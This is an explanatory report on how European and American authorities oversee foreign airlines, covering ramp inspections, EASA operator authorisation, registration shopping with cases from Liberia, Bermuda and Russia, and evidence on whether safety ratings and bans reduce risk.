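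The European Commission also lists airlines that do not serve Europe, to warn people who travel elsewhere, according to its *Questions and Answers* (2023). A tourist who flies to Nepal on a Gulf airline, for example, may then take a domestic flight. An airline that does not serve Europe might also reach it through a lease, one of the gaps that the 2005 law was meant to close.

These airlines can also lose business when the EU lists them. Suppose a traveller buys a single ticket from Paris to Dar es Salaam and on to Zanzibar, and the EU then bans the Tanzanian airline operating the last flight. Under Article 12 of Regulation 2111/2005, the seller must offer a refund or another route if the traveller chooses not to take that flight, even though it is entirely within Tanzania. Sellers therefore have a reason to avoid airlines that the EU might ban. A country-wide ban can hurt even an airline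 that has never flown to Europe and that no European inspector has visited.

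## How are individual foreign airlines checked?

European authorities check individual foreign airlines in two ways. National inspectors board parked aircraft for ramp inspections, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) decides whether each non-EU airline may fly commercially to the EU. The United States also approves each foreign airline, but it relies more on its rating of the airline's home regulator.

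### Ramp inspections

A ramp inspection has to fit between an aircraft's arrival and its next departure. The inspectors work for the country where the aircraft has landed, and a foreign airline must let them board at any time, with or without notice. Their checklist had 52 headings in 2025. On the flight deck they check the pilots' licences, the manuals, the fuel calculations and the technical log, which records the aircraft's defects and repairs. In the cabin they check equipment such as emergency exits, oxygen and seat belts. Outside they look for damage, leaks, worn tyres and missing fasteners, and in the hold they check how the airline has secured the cargo.

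Inspectors hold foreign airlines to ICAO's standards and European airlines to EU rules, according to OPSGROUP, an association of flight operators. The inspectors sort faults into three categories. The examples come from EASA's *2025 output of the EU RAMP Inspection Programme* (2026).

| Category | Effect on safety | Example | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor | A missing fastener on a part that carries little load | The inspector tells the captain. |
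| 2 | Significant | No sign that the airline has noticed or is monitoring a significant defect | The authority also writes to the airline and its regulator, and asks the airline to prevent a repeat. |
| 3 | Major | Cargo without enough nets or straps to hold it in place | The airline must also correct the fault before departure or accept restrictions on the flight. If the crew seems likely to leave anyway, the authority grounds the aircraft. |

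Inspections rarely lead to a grounding. FlightGlobal reported that 120 of the 11,703 inspections in 2010 led to restrictions and 12 to a grounding. An airline that disputes a finding must appeal to the country that made it, because EASA does not settle such disagreements.

### How findings direct later inspections

An airline that lands in Europe more often usually collects more findings, so authorities compare findings per inspection. The simplest version, in ICAO's *Ratio of Findings per Inspection*, counts every finding equally. A weighted ratio counts serious findings more. The example below uses invented airlines and weights, with a minor finding scoring 0, a significant one 1 and a major one 2.

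| | Airline X | Airline Y |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 20 | 20 |
| Minor findings | 12 | 24 |
| Significant findings | 6 | 4 |
| Major findings | 4 | 0 |
| Unweighted ratio | 22 ÷ 20 = 1.10 | 28 ÷ 20 = 1.40 |
| Weighted ratio | (6 + 4 × 2) ÷ 20 = 0.70 | 4 ÷ 20 = 0.20 |

Airline Y looks worse on a simple count of faults because its aircraft have many loose screws and faded labels, but airline X looks worse when serious faults are given more weight.

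Suppose the authorities can carry out 90 inspections of these two airlines next year and divide them in proportion to each airline's weighted ratio multiplied by its traffic. If both airlines fly equally often, X gets 70 inspections and Y gets 20. If Y flies three and a half times as often as X, each gets 45.

EASA's real system also combines traffic with a measure of confidence in the airline. EASA's *SAFA inspections*, a conference presentation on a 2018 trial, gives figures for ten heavily inspected operators, whose ratios in 2017 ranged from 0.15 to 0.57. Inspectors checked them 1,224 times that year, but EASA's targets for 2018 totalled only 557. The operators with the lowest and highest ratios had targets of 65 and 67 inspections respectively, so the ratio was clearly not the only influence on the targets.

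National authorities have some choice about which aircraft to inspect. Under EASA's *Annex II to ED Decision 2019/007/R* (2019), their priorities include aircraft they suspect of breaking the rules and airlines that nobody has inspected in the past 12 months. Grounds for suspicion include a fault on another of the airline's aircraft and evidence that the state of registry is neglecting its oversight.

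The ratio is unreliable for an airline with few inspections. Inspectors checked 1,229 operators in 2025, about nine times each on average. With the invented weights, one extra major finding in nine inspections would raise an airline's ratio by 0.22, which is more than Y's whole score. The result also depends on the inspector. ICAO warns that a very high share of inspections without findings may point to a problem with the inspections.

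### The results for 2025

Inspectors from 48 states carried out 10,683 inspections at 346 airports in 2025. They recorded 9,844 findings, of which 4,754 were minor, 3,048 significant and 2,042 major. These totals are approximate, because the source's table of checklist items adds up to 10,099 findings. The comparison below uses that table and leaves out private flights and a few other inspections.

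| | Non-European airlines | European airlines |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 5,333 | 4,909 |
| Findings per inspection | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Major findings per 100 inspections | 22 | 17 |

The two groups had surprisingly similar results, and the same four checklist items produced the most findings in both. But this does not show that regulators outside Europe are nearly as good as those inside it. The EU keeps the airlines it trusts least out of its airports, so inspectors rarely see them. Inspectors also choose some aircraft because they already suspect a problem, and they apply different rules to the two groups.

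In 2010, just under 20 per cent of inspections of EU airlines produced a major finding, compared with 48 per cent for African airlines and a similar share for Latin American ones.

### What a ramp inspection misses

A ramp inspector, who checks parked aircraft, can see that a pilot holds a valid licence, but not how well the pilot trained for it. European experts visiting Precision Air in Tanzania found that its pilot training lacked a module on recovering from an unusual attitude, which a ramp inspection would not have revealed.

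Maintenance is easier to judge, though only from indirect evidence. The most common significant finding in 2025, with 604 cases, was a defect that the airline showed no sign of having identified or monitored. In another 221 cases, someone knew of a defect but had not reported or assessed it. Repeated findings like these suggest that an airline tolerates faults, but they cannot show whether its managers pressure mechanics or what happens during a major overhaul.

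False records are even harder to detect. In 2025, inspectors reported only two cases in which the log recorded maintenance that nobody had done, both at European airlines. Such fraud may be rare, but an inspector with an hour to read the log could not tell a careful forgery from a genuine entry.

It is uncertain whether ramp findings predict accidents. ICAO classes its ratio as a "predictive or leading" indicator, but this means only that the ratio measures activity before an accident. The definition includes no evidence that airlines with high ratios crash more often, which would be hard to establish because accidents are rare. At the world average of 1.27 accidents per million flights, an airline with 20,000 flights a year would expect one accident in about 39 years, or one in 13 years if its risk were three times the average. A convincing study would therefore have to combine many airlines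 over many years and account for inspectors looking hardest at the airlines they already distrust. Until such a study exists, the ratio is better evidence of how well an airline follows the rules than of how likely it is to crash.

### Third-country operator authorisation

Since 2014, *Regulation 452/2014* has required non-EU airlines to get EASA's authorisation before flying commercially to, from or within the EU. EASA took over the assessment of foreign airlines from the member states, which had each done it under national law. The current rules appear in EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Third Country Operators* (2026).

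An airline must apply at least 30 days before its first planned flight. It sends EASA its air operator certificate, the approvals attached to it, and its plans for flying to Europe. If an aircraft is registered in another country, EASA can ask for the lease and for any agreement between the two states about who supervises the aircraft.

EASA then has 30 days to complete an initial assessment. A computer model compares information about the airline and its home state from trusted sources inside and outside the agency. The overall assessment considers ramp findings, accidents, industry audits, and ICAO's audits of the regulator. The model's results help EASA decide how closely to examine the airline, but they do not determine whether it is approved. If EASA trusts both the airline and its regulator and knows of no safety concerns, it approves the airline without further assessment.

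If EASA has doubts, it can ask for more documents, question the airline or audit it on site, and the 30-day limit no longer applies. A new applicant must correct every fault EASA finds before it can start flying. EASA must also refuse if there is evidence of major deficiencies in how the home state oversees its airlines, so a good airline can be refused because of its regulator.

An authorisation has no expiry date, but EASA normally reviews each airline at least every 24 months. It can extend the interval to 48 months if the airline has a good record and an effective regulator. If standards seem to have fallen, EASA must put the airline under intensified surveillance. It may then audit the airline, demand regular reports, or stop it from adding aircraft or routes to Europe.

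EASA grades its findings on two levels. A Level 2 finding is a breach that could lower safety, and the airline gets time to correct it. A Level 1 finding is a significant breach that does lower safety or seriously endangers flights. Several Level 2 findings can justify a Level 1 finding if they point to a failure in how the airline is run. EASA must respond to a Level 1 finding by limiting or suspending the airline's authorisation. If a suspended airline has not corrected its problems within 12 months, EASA may revoke the authorisation.

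### How authorisation differs from the Air Safety List

An airline needs EASA's permission to start flying to Europe, whereas the European Commission must find grounds to put an airline on the Air Safety List.

| | EASA authorisation | EU Air Safety List |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | EASA | The European Commission, with a committee of national experts |
| Airlines covered | Non-EU airlines that want to fly commercially to the EU | Any airline, including those that never fly to Europe |
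| Flights over the EU without landing | Not covered | Covered by a full ban |
| Action against a whole country | EASA decides on each airline separately. | The Commission can ban every airline the country certifies. |
| Where an airline can challenge a decision | EASA's appeal process | The EU's General Court |

EASA must revoke a banned airline's authorisation. It must also tell the Commission and member states whenever it rejects an application or suspends an airline. The Commission can then decide whether to propose a ban.

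Air Express Algeria applied to EASA on 2 June 2025 for permission to fly to Europe, but could not produce verifiable evidence of a training programme for its pilots. EASA refused the application on 19 December. Eight other findings were still open at the time because the airline had not properly analysed their causes. In March 2026 the Commission told the airline that its case had gone before the Air Safety Committee because of the refusal. In June the Commission banned the airline from flying to or over Europe.

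### TAAG Angola Airlines, 2025

EASA's rules also apply to an airline that the EU has exempted from a country-wide ban. TAAG Angola Airlines went on the Air Safety List in July 2007, and the Commission lifted the last restrictions on the airline in April 2019.

EASA later found serious problems in TAAG's flight operations, airworthiness and safety management, and put the airline under intensified surveillance. The European Commission's *Reglamento de Ejecución (UE) 2026/1317 de la Comisión* (2026), the Spanish text of the June 2026 update, dates this to November 2024, but the Commission's previous update dates it to early 2025.

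An EASA team audited the Angolan airline TAAG on 3 and 4 April 2025 and made fifteen Level 2 findings. EASA judged that together these findings showed a wider failure and added a Level 1 finding. The audit also found that the Angolan regulator's oversight of TAAG was incomplete and below international standards.

On 30 April EASA told TAAG that it intended to suspend the airline's authorisation, and gave TAAG until 14 May to take corrective action. TAAG submitted a plan that EASA accepted, and on 23 June EASA ended the suspension process, so TAAG kept its authorisation.

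Carrying out the plan took much longer. EASA returned from 22 to 24 April 2026, a year after the first audit, and closed the serious finding. But it also found twelve new breaches and kept TAAG under intensified surveillance.

The regulator responded more slowly than the airline. The Commission sent it four formal letters between June and December 2025, but still had incomplete answers when the two sides met on 11 March 2026. The missing information included details about the operator certificates Angola had issued. The Commission had also said it might reconsider its 2019 decision to exempt TAAG and Heli Malongo, the other Angolan airline free to fly to the EU. It left both exemptions in place in June 2026.

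### Pakistan International Airlines, 2020–2025

A ramp inspector abroad could hardly detect a pilot's licence obtained by cheating, because the document itself is genuine and comes from the national authority. Pakistan's licensing scandal exposed this problem. On 22 May 2020 a Pakistan International Airlines (PIA) jet crashed in Karachi, killing 97 of the 99 people on board. A month later the aviation minister told parliament that 262 of the country's 860 active pilots held suspect licences, and that some had paid other people to sit their exams. Later checks cleared many of the 262.

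EASA suspended PIA's authorisation from 1 July 2020, which stopped the airline's existing flights to Europe. Two weeks later the FAA put Pakistan in Category 2. No airline had regular scheduled flights between Pakistan and the United States at the time, according to the FAA (2020), so the American decision prevented only future services.

The suspension was originally for six months but lasted more than four years. The Commission did not put PIA on the Air Safety List during that time, so an airline can lose its access to Europe without appearing on the public list of bans. EASA lifted the suspension in late November 2024, and PIA resumed flights to Paris in January 2025. The Commission was still briefing its safety committee on Pakistan in 2026. Pakistan no longer has an FAA rating, so PIA still cannot start flying its own aircraft to the United States.

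### American approval under Part 129

Part 129 of the US aviation regulations requires a foreign airline to hold operations specifications, a document in which the FAA sets the terms for the airline's flights to the United States. The airline must follow ICAO's standards on crew licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness, the same areas the FAA examines when it rates a country's regulator. It also needs economic permission from the Department of Transportation.

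The FAA relies on the operator certificate from the airline's home regulator instead of certifying the airline again. FAA inspectors can check the airline's aircraft when they land, and the agency can change or suspend the airline's operations specifications. Europe's system gives more attention to the airline itself, with a separate risk assessment and, if there are doubts, an audit at the airline's offices.

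Although Angola's regulator is weak, EASA could examine the Angolan airline TAAG and let it keep flying to Europe while the EU banned most other Angolan airlines. But Angola has no current FAA rating, so TAAG cannot start US services with its own aircraft and crews until the regulator reaches Category 1.

Checks on individual airlines can also reveal problems that a country rating would not. When EASA examined Air Express Algeria, it found that the airline could not document its pilots' training, even though Algeria was not under a country-wide ban at the time.

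These checks are a poor substitute for a working regulator, since EASA's first audit of TAAG lasted only two days. They also cover only airlines that fly to Europe or apply to do so. EASA does not audit Angola's domestic airlines, so their passengers depend on Angola's regulator, which failed to answer the Commission's letters in full.

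## Can operators escape strict oversight by changing country?

An operator can often change which country supervises it, but other countries don't have to trust the new regulator. A company that carries cargo between African airstrips may never be inspected by European authorities, and if its own regulator becomes strict, it can look for a more lenient one. Choosing a country of registration or certification because its oversight is lax is called registration shopping. Many airlines register aircraft abroad for other reasons, such as tax or a lender's wishes, so foreign registration alone does not indicate evasion.

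### Four different moves

| Move | Who supervises afterwards | Is it legal? |
|---|---|---|
| Registering an aircraft abroad | The new state of registry is responsible for the aircraft's airworthiness. The airline's own regulator still supervises its flights. | Yes |
| Getting an operator certificate abroad | The new state of the operator supervises training, manuals and flights. The aircraft may stay on its old register. | Yes, if the company is really based there |
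| Leasing an aircraft with its crew | The regulator of the airline that supplies the crew supervises the flights. | Yes, though governments may require approval |
| Using a forged or unauthorised registration | Possibly nobody. The country whose marks are on the aircraft may not know that it is flying. | No |

An airline with badly trained pilots gains little by re-registering its aircraft, because the state of the operator still supervises the training. To escape that supervision, the airline would need an operating certificate from another country. An airline that wants to avoid expensive repairs gains more from a lenient state of registry.

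Leasing an aircraft with its crew can improve oversight, as when a banned airline leases from a well-regulated one. But passengers lose protection if an airline with a strict regulator leases from a country with a weak regulator.

### What the rules prevent

Articles 17 and 18 of the Chicago Convention limit an aircraft to one nationality and one valid registration at a time, but the owner can move it from one register to another. Article 19 leaves the conditions for registration to national law. Article 20 requires the aircraft to display its nationality and registration marks, and Article 21 requires states to tell one another, on request, who owns an aircraft on their registers.

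None of these articles requires the aircraft or its owner to have any connection with the country of registration. A state can insist on one, but it can also register an aircraft that will never land there. Article 21 is of little use if the state keeps poor records.

The rule for operator certificates is stricter. The state of the operator is the country where the company has its principal place of business, according to a Bermuda Civil Aviation Authority guide for operators (BCAA (2025)). A company run from Dubai should therefore not be able to get its certificate from a country where it has only a postal address. But the authority that issues the certificate also decides whether the company is really based there, and a weak authority may not check.

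Article 83 bis deals with aircraft that operate far from their state of registry. That state can transfer four duties to the state of the operator: enforcing the rules of the air, licensing the radio, certifying airworthiness and licensing the crew. The state of registry is then no longer responsible for them. Other parties to Article 83 bis must respect the transfer once the two states have registered their agreement with ICAO or notified them directly.

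ICAO's members approved the article in 1980, but it came into force only on 20 June 1997, and 180 states have now joined, according to an ICAO presentation. Before then, states could delegate these duties only as "a matter of practical convenience", according to a note in ICAO's standards reproduced by GlobalSpec. Third countries could still hold the state of registry responsible.

Few states have used the article properly. States had registered 412 agreements by the end of 2016, according to GlobalSpec's description of ICAO's manual. In a paper for its Legal Committee, ICAO reported that most of the agreements its auditors reviewed transferred none of the four duties and instead covered surveillance that the state of the operator had to carry out anyway. Most of the transfers that took effect concerned pilot licences. Under such an agreement, the state of registry remains responsible for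 the airworthiness of an aircraft it seldom sees, and each government may assume that the other is inspecting it.

### Cargo operators and African registers

The best evidence of registration shopping comes from a UN investigation into arms smuggling. In December 2000, a panel of experts on the diamond and arms trade that sustained the war in Sierra Leone reported that many aircraft flying under the flag of neighbouring Liberia were apparently unknown to the Liberian authorities, who never inspected them (UN Security Council, 2000, copy kept by the University of Pennsylvania African Studies Center).

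Liberia had also given an outsider authority over its register. In November 1999 its transport minister authorised Sanjivan Ruprah, a Kenyan whom the panel called a well-known weapons dealer, to act as the aviation regulator's worldwide agent and put the register in order. Ruprah was travelling on a Liberian diplomatic passport under another name, and the transport and justice ministries and the police told the panel they did not know him.

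Air Cess, a cargo airline run by the arms trafficker Victor Bout, moved between countries whenever it got into trouble. UN investigators studying the sanctions on Angola found that it could relocate overnight without explanation, because several countries offered it a registration with "no questions asked". Some agencies advertised that, for a fee, they could register an aircraft without anyone inspecting it in the country concerned. The investigators, whose text is reproduced in *Victor Bout and Angola Sanctions*, also wrote that competition was so strong that the owner of a single aircraft might have few ways to stay in business without taking risks, and that a few illegal flights could pay very well.

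A regulator acting alone could do little to stop operators from changing country, since striking an aircraft off its register only sent the operator to the next one. International action was more promising. The European Union told the UN Security Council that traffickers were using Liberia's aircraft register to move arms. In 2001 the Council demanded that Liberia ground every aircraft on the register, according to the United Nations.

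The second response came from the United Arab Emirates, a country where the aircraft landed. It barred aircraft registered in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Equatorial Guinea, São Tomé and Príncipe, Sierra Leone and Swaziland, according to eTurboNews' *United Arab Emirates bans Congo registered aircraft*. Operators who needed Emirati airports could then no longer use those registers. The ban also excluded any honest owners on them. In June 2026 the EU still banned all airlines from these countries except Swaziland, now called Eswatini.

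Neither response stops an operator that never leaves a lawless area. UN experts on the Democratic Republic of the Congo reported insufficient safety oversight there and violations that aircraft operators committed "with total impunity" (UN Security Council, 2006). Europe and the Emirates can refuse such aircraft at their own airports, but only the Congolese authorities can stop them from flying within the country.

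### Forged registrations

Some operators use a fake registration instead of registering in a country with a lenient regulator. In June 2020, UN experts reported that aircraft with Armenian marks were carrying weapons, ammunition and soldiers for the Congolese government. Sarukhanyan reports in *Planes with Fake Armenian Registration* that Armenia had removed some of these aircraft from its register long before, so the marks were forged. Armenia's regulator had no duty to inspect aircraft it had removed, and no other authority had taken over.

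An airport inspector can easily expose this kind of forgery by checking the marks against the country's current register. This requires a public list or a quick reply from the other government, and the operator can avoid the check by using airports that don't make it. The risk is greatest when an aircraft is moving between registers, because a buyer can claim that the new papers are on their way. ICAO now covers such moves as a separate subject in its operational safety work, called *Cross Border Transfers*.

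### Bermuda and other offshore registers

Bermuda, a small British territory, had more than 900 aircraft on its register in early 2022, according to The Moscow Times (2022). Many Russian airlines registered their aircraft there to reassure other countries, so that airports around the world would accept them, according to Aviation24.be's *Bermuda CAA suspends certificates of Russian aircraft*. Tax was another attraction, as Bermuda has a reputation as a tax haven.

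Leasing companies and banks also have reason to prefer such a register. Bermuda removes an aircraft from its register only when the owner asks and any registered mortgage has been settled. Ireland, home to many of the largest leasing companies, has the same policy. An airline that stops paying therefore cannot legally move the aircraft to a friendlier country's register. The Isle of Man's register, also a British offshore register, mainly serves private and business jets, so it has little bearing on airline safety.

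Like Liberia, Bermuda registered aircraft that rarely or never came to its airports. But Bermuda's aviation authority knew which aircraft were on its register, approved the companies that maintained them, and sent inspectors abroad. In March 2022 it also suspended the certificates of most of the aircraft on the register.

### Russia loses its Bermudan certificates

At that time, 745 aircraft, or three-quarters of Russia's commercial fleet, were on Bermuda's register, according to figures from the consultancy IBA reported by FreightWaves. The two governments had an Article 83 bis agreement, but Bermuda remained responsible for the aircraft's airworthiness.

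After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union, the United States and Britain restricted the supply of aircraft, parts and technical help to Russia. BCAA's *The Provisional Suspension of Certificates of Airworthiness* (2022) explains why the authority could no longer be satisfied that the aircraft were fit to fly:

- EU sanctions restricted its oversight work, and the British government advised that travel to Russia was unsafe for its inspectors.
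- Airbus and Boeing could no longer send Russian airlines up-to-date airworthiness data, which mechanics need for inspections and repairs.
- European maintenance companies could do much less work on the aircraft, and Western suppliers could not sell parts for them.
- Leasing companies had to end their contracts, but some Russian airlines kept flying the aircraft after the leases and the approved maintenance arrangements had ended.

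Bermuda suspended the certificates of all aircraft under the agreement from 23:59 UTC on 12 March. For aircraft in the air, the suspension took effect on landing. The suspension should have grounded the aircraft, but The Jerusalem Post reported that flight-tracking data showed a few dozen still flying over Russia.

The suspension covered more than 700 aircraft, roughly four-fifths of Bermuda's register, so the authority risked most of its business. But the sanctions gave it little choice, so the case does not show how strictly it would have treated a large customer in normal times. The authority kept its agreements with Azerbaijan and Tajikistan, according to BCAA's *Status of Bermuda Registered Aircraft Not Operated by Russian Air Operators* (2022).

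### A second register for the same aircraft

On 19 March 2022 the Russian government adopted Decree 411, which allowed Russian airlines to register leased foreign aircraft in Russia without proof of their removal from the previous country's register. Three days later the transport minister, Vitaly Savelyev, told the upper house of parliament that Russia had already transferred almost 800 aircraft to its register and would not return them. "If we did, Russia would remain without aviation," he said, according to ICAO's *Infractions of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2022). Irish leasing companies alone owned 515 aircraft in the Russian fleet, worth about $10 billion.

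Bermuda and Ireland kept the aircraft on their registers because the owners had not asked them to remove the aircraft. The Russian registrations were therefore invalid under Article 18, and so were the Russian certificates of airworthiness that depended on them.

Some foreign airports accepted the aircraft anyway. Ural Airlines flew Airbus jets with suspended certificates to Tajikistan and Kyrgyzstan between March and May. On 6 June an Aeroflot A330 flew from Colombo to Moscow, three months after Bermuda had suspended the aircraft's certificate. The receiving states could have known about the suspensions, because on 18 March ICAO had posted details of such aircraft on a secure website and written to all its members.

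On 28 March ICAO asked Russia how it made sure that other countries had removed aircraft from their registers before it registered them. Russia supplied no evidence that they had, and ICAO issued its significant safety concern in June. On 22 June the ICAO Council decided by a majority that Russia had infringed the Convention. The Assembly later adopted Resolution A41-2 on the infractions.

The European Commission had acted sooner, banning 21 Russian airlines in April 2022 because Russia's regulator had let them operate hundreds of foreign-owned aircraft without valid safety approval. The Commission said the ban was "not another sanction" and rested only on safety, FlightGlobal reported. In June the Commission added another airline, I Fly. EU sanctions had already closed European airspace to Russian airlines, so the ban made little immediate difference. But if the sanctions ended, the ban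 would stay in force until the Commission was satisfied about safety.

### Russia's objections and the position in 2026

In September 2025 Russia asked ICAO's Assembly to rescind the 2022 resolution. Russia's *ICAO Policies and Procedures for Assigning the Significant Safety Concern Status (SSC)* (2025) calls the safety concern politically motivated and points out that ICAO issued it without visiting Russia. Russia scored 80.69 per cent in its last full audit, in 2014–2015, well above the world average. It also complains that the public warning covers its whole airworthiness system, although thousands of its aircraft have only ever had one valid registration.

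The objection that ICAO did not visit is weak, because ICAO could establish the double registration from documents and Savelyev had described it in public. An audit score also does not answer criticism of something Russia did seven years later. The complaint about scope is more reasonable, because a traveller cannot tell from the standard warning whether it concerns a Russian-built aircraft that was never leased or a Boeing still on the Irish register.

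The dispute is unresolved, and the EU still bans the Russian airlines. The EU Air Safety Committee considered 14 countries that spring, but Russia was not among them, according to the preamble in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/1317* (2026).

Registering the aircraft in Russia has allowed its airlines to keep them, but it does not give the airlines access to parts. Nearly a fifth of the aircraft at Russia's largest airlines are now out of service, twice the normal share, according to Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (2026). The government has asked Vietnam to lease it aircraft with crews and maintenance. Vietnam's regulator would then normally supervise the flights, and the aircraft would have only one registration.

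Such a lease would solve the safety problem better than Decree 411 did, but it would conflict with the sanctions. The aircraft would be Airbuses or Boeings, so the Vietnamese airlines could face American penalties. The EU can also extend its flight ban to foreign airlines that operate domestic flights in Russia, according to CAPA's *European Commission places four Russian airports under transactional bans* (2026).

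### Does lax registration cause accidents?

Moving to a country with weaker oversight probably raises the risk of accidents, because an owner can put off repairs more easily if nobody inspects the aircraft. But no study has isolated the effect. The UN panels investigated arms deliveries and did not calculate accident rates. The aircraft in their reports were often old Antonovs that used makeshift runways in war zones, which would be dangerous wherever the aircraft were registered.

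A fair test would follow the same aircraft on the same routes before and after a change of register. Russia's case comes close, because hundreds of airliners changed register within weeks and mostly kept their airlines and crews. But they lost their supply of parts and technical data at the same time, so a rise in accidents could not be attributed to the change of register alone.

Russia reports an average of 1.6 accidents per million departures in 2020–2024, compared with 2.0 for all ICAO members. That average includes two years before the re-registration and aircraft that never changed register. IATA puts the accident rate for the Commonwealth of Independent States at about 1.8 times the world rate in 2021–2025, but that figure includes other countries. Neither figure can therefore show how re-registration affected safety.

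Even with good data, a large effect might take years to detect. Suppose the 800 re-registered aircraft each made 1,000 flights a year. At the world accident rate, they would have about three accidents in three years. If their risk had doubled, the expected number would be six. But even if the risk had not changed, there would be about a 1 in 12 chance of six or more accidents.

Nobody publishes a count of aircraft whose owners chose a register for its laxity, and motives are hard to prove. Most of the documented cases of cargo operators repeatedly changing registers are about twenty years old. Operators now have less to gain from some of these moves, because an EU ban on a whole country also covers airlines that get their certificates there later. Kyrgyzstan was under such a ban but reformed its oversight enough to leave the list. The forged Armenian marks show that some operators were still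 evading registration rules in 2020. Russia's fleet is by far the largest known case of irregular registration, but the government made that decision, to keep the aircraft.

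## Do ratings and bans make flying safer?

Ratings and bans keep some poorly supervised airlines away from American and European airports, and they have pushed some governments to reform their regulators. The evidence that they prevent crashes is much weaker. Accidents are so rare that one country's record can seldom show whether ratings or bans prevented any, so the evidence consists mostly of inspection results, interviews and estimates of lost business.

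### How they could work

| Possible effect | Evidence it would leave | Why that evidence could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping unsafe aircraft out | Fewer faults and accidents among foreign airlines in the US or EU | The same airlines may be just as dangerous elsewhere. |
| Pressing governments through lost income | Airlines lose business, the government reforms its regulator, and accidents at home become rarer. | The government may have reformed for other reasons. |
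| Informing passengers | Travellers and tour operators choose other airlines. | They may be reacting to a recent crash. |
| Deterring countries not yet listed | Regulators correct faults when they learn of an investigation. | Nobody can observe the ban that would otherwise have followed. |

An American downgrade to Category 2 does little to keep a country's aircraft out of the United States, since its airlines can continue their existing flights. It may even keep older aircraft in use. Skift (2023) reported that during Mexico's downgrade, Aeroméxico said it could not fly newly delivered planes to the United States.

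A European ban keeps an airline out completely only if neighbouring countries enforce the same ban. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EC) No 2111/2005* (2019), which reviews how the Air Safety List had worked since 2006, describes a foreign airline that got round several national bans before the common list existed. The airline landed at the nearest airports that still admitted it and took its passengers onward by bus.

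### Fewer faults on parked aircraft

The evaluation's main figures come from ramp inspections. The average ratio of findings for operators worldwide fell from 1.67 in 2006 to 0.85 in 2009 and 0.65 in February 2018. About four-fifths of the fall came in the list's first three years, as one would expect if the list caused it.

But the average would also fall if the worst airlines stopped coming. Suppose a tenth of the inspections in 2006 were of airlines with a ratio of 5.0, and the rest were of airlines with a ratio of 1.3. The average would be 1.67, and banning the worst airlines would cut it to 1.3 even if nobody repaired anything. The later figures also include inspections in countries outside Europe, such as Canada and Singapore, whose inspectors may see different airlines.

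Under either explanation, Europe's airports received fewer faulty aircraft, so the figures are reasonable evidence that such aircraft were kept out. Passengers elsewhere gain only if the airlines themselves improved. Even a real improvement in the ratio cannot show how many crashes were avoided, because it is uncertain whether ramp inspection findings predict accidents.

### Reforms after a ban

Kazakhstan is the evaluation's main example of a ban that changed a government's behaviour. Kazakh officials and airlines said the ban put aviation safety on the political agenda for several years, until the reforms were solid enough for the Commission to lift the ban. Neighbouring Kyrgyzstan took almost 20 years to leave the list. By June 2018 seven countries had left it, but others listed in 2006 were still on it in 2019.

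The people consulted for the evaluation agreed that the list had raised safety standards abroad. However, 71 of the 103 usable survey answers came from EU institutions or member states' authorities, and only 15 came from aviation authorities outside the EU. The consultants who did the research also interviewed 44 people and studied Kazakhstan, Mozambique and Zambia in depth. They chose countries that had already left the list, which biased the case studies toward countries that had improved.

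The evaluation's plan listed trends in accidents involving EU passengers as a measure of effectiveness, but its chapter on effectiveness gives no accident figures. The chapter concludes that the list protects passengers because the Commission identified unsafe airlines and kept them out. That conclusion assumes the Commission chose the right airlines, which is part of what an evaluation should test. *Checking the List* (Werfelman, 2010) reports that the Commission had already called the list "a success story from every angle" in an earlier review.

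Deterrence is even harder to establish. The European Commission says that only a limited fraction of its investigations ended in a ban, but some of the airlines it didn't ban may never have deserved one. Its better evidence is that foreign regulators have often restricted an airline's flights or withdrawn its certificate when shown proof of serious faults. These decisions affect passengers in the airline's home country as well as in Europe.

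American claims have a similar weakness. A speaker quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation said that the US rating programme had probably done more for international aviation safety than any other, and had helped more than 100 countries improve. That count does not show how many would have improved without the programme.

Better compliance may also partly reflect better paperwork. A government that wants its airlines back in Europe has a strong incentive to produce the documents that assessors request. Armenia declared 31 of its 58 observations closed in 2025 but could not show that it had solved the problems. Safer flying often requires a new aviation law or inspection manual, but these prevent crashes only if inspectors use them to stop unsafe flights.

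### What a downgrade costs

Lost income can press a government into reform only if a downgrade costs its country money. Two statistical studies have tried to measure that cost, but neither examines accidents.

Sarmidi, Khairuddin and Zainuddin (2021), in *The Economic Impacts of Air Safety Rating Downgrade for Malaysia*, compared air passenger numbers in six countries that the FAA had downgraded with those in 12 other countries, using annual data from 1994 to 2018. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group with the change in the other, and estimated that a downgrade cut passenger numbers by 22.7 per cent.

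This estimate is very uncertain, as its standard error implies a 95 per cent interval from a fall of about 42 per cent to a rise of about 3 per cent. The estimate also seems too large, because Category 2 restricts only services to the United States and American codeshares, while the study counts all air passengers. The comparison group includes China, Germany and the United States, and the published equation has no separate term for lasting differences between countries, so part of the result may reflect the downgraded countries' smaller aviation markets.

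Sarmidi and colleagues then used the estimate to simulate the effects of Malaysia's 2019 downgrade. They calculated a loss of 722.5 million ringgit, or 0.06 per cent of GDP, and about 2,540 jobs. The pandemic disrupted air travel within months of the downgrade, so the forecast could not be checked against Malaysia's actual traffic.

The Philippines offers more direct evidence, because it received an American downgrade in January 2008 and a European ban in April 2010. *The impact of government failure on tourism in the Philippines* (Manuela and de Vera, 2015) analysed monthly tourism data from 2000 to 2012. The table gives its estimates for the first 12 months after each decision.

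| | After the US downgrade | After the EU ban |
|---|---|---|
| Tourism receipts per month | Down $28.3 million | Down $13.7 million |
| Tourist arrivals per month | Up 32,000 | Up 51,600 |
| Average length of stay | Up about a quarter of a night | Down more than 1.2 nights |

Foreigners kept visiting the Philippines after the ban, perhaps because they could fly in on foreign airlines. Many were also Filipinos with foreign passports visiting their families. Visits became shorter, possibly because some visitors skipped trips between islands on local airlines.

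Manuela and de Vera estimate that the downgrade cost about $450 million a year in the longer term, or 16 per cent of tourism receipts. But their long-term measure covers every month from January 2008 to the end of the data, so anything else that reduced tourists' spending in those years, including the financial crisis, could appear as an effect of the downgrade. They adjusted for economic growth in rich countries and for international shocks, but because they studied only one country, they could not see what would have happened without the downgrade. They found that the European ban had a positive long-term effect on receipts, which suggests that their estimates also reflected other changes.

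If the $450 million estimate is right, even pressure on that scale can work slowly. The Philippines did not regain Category 1 until April 2014, more than six years after losing it.

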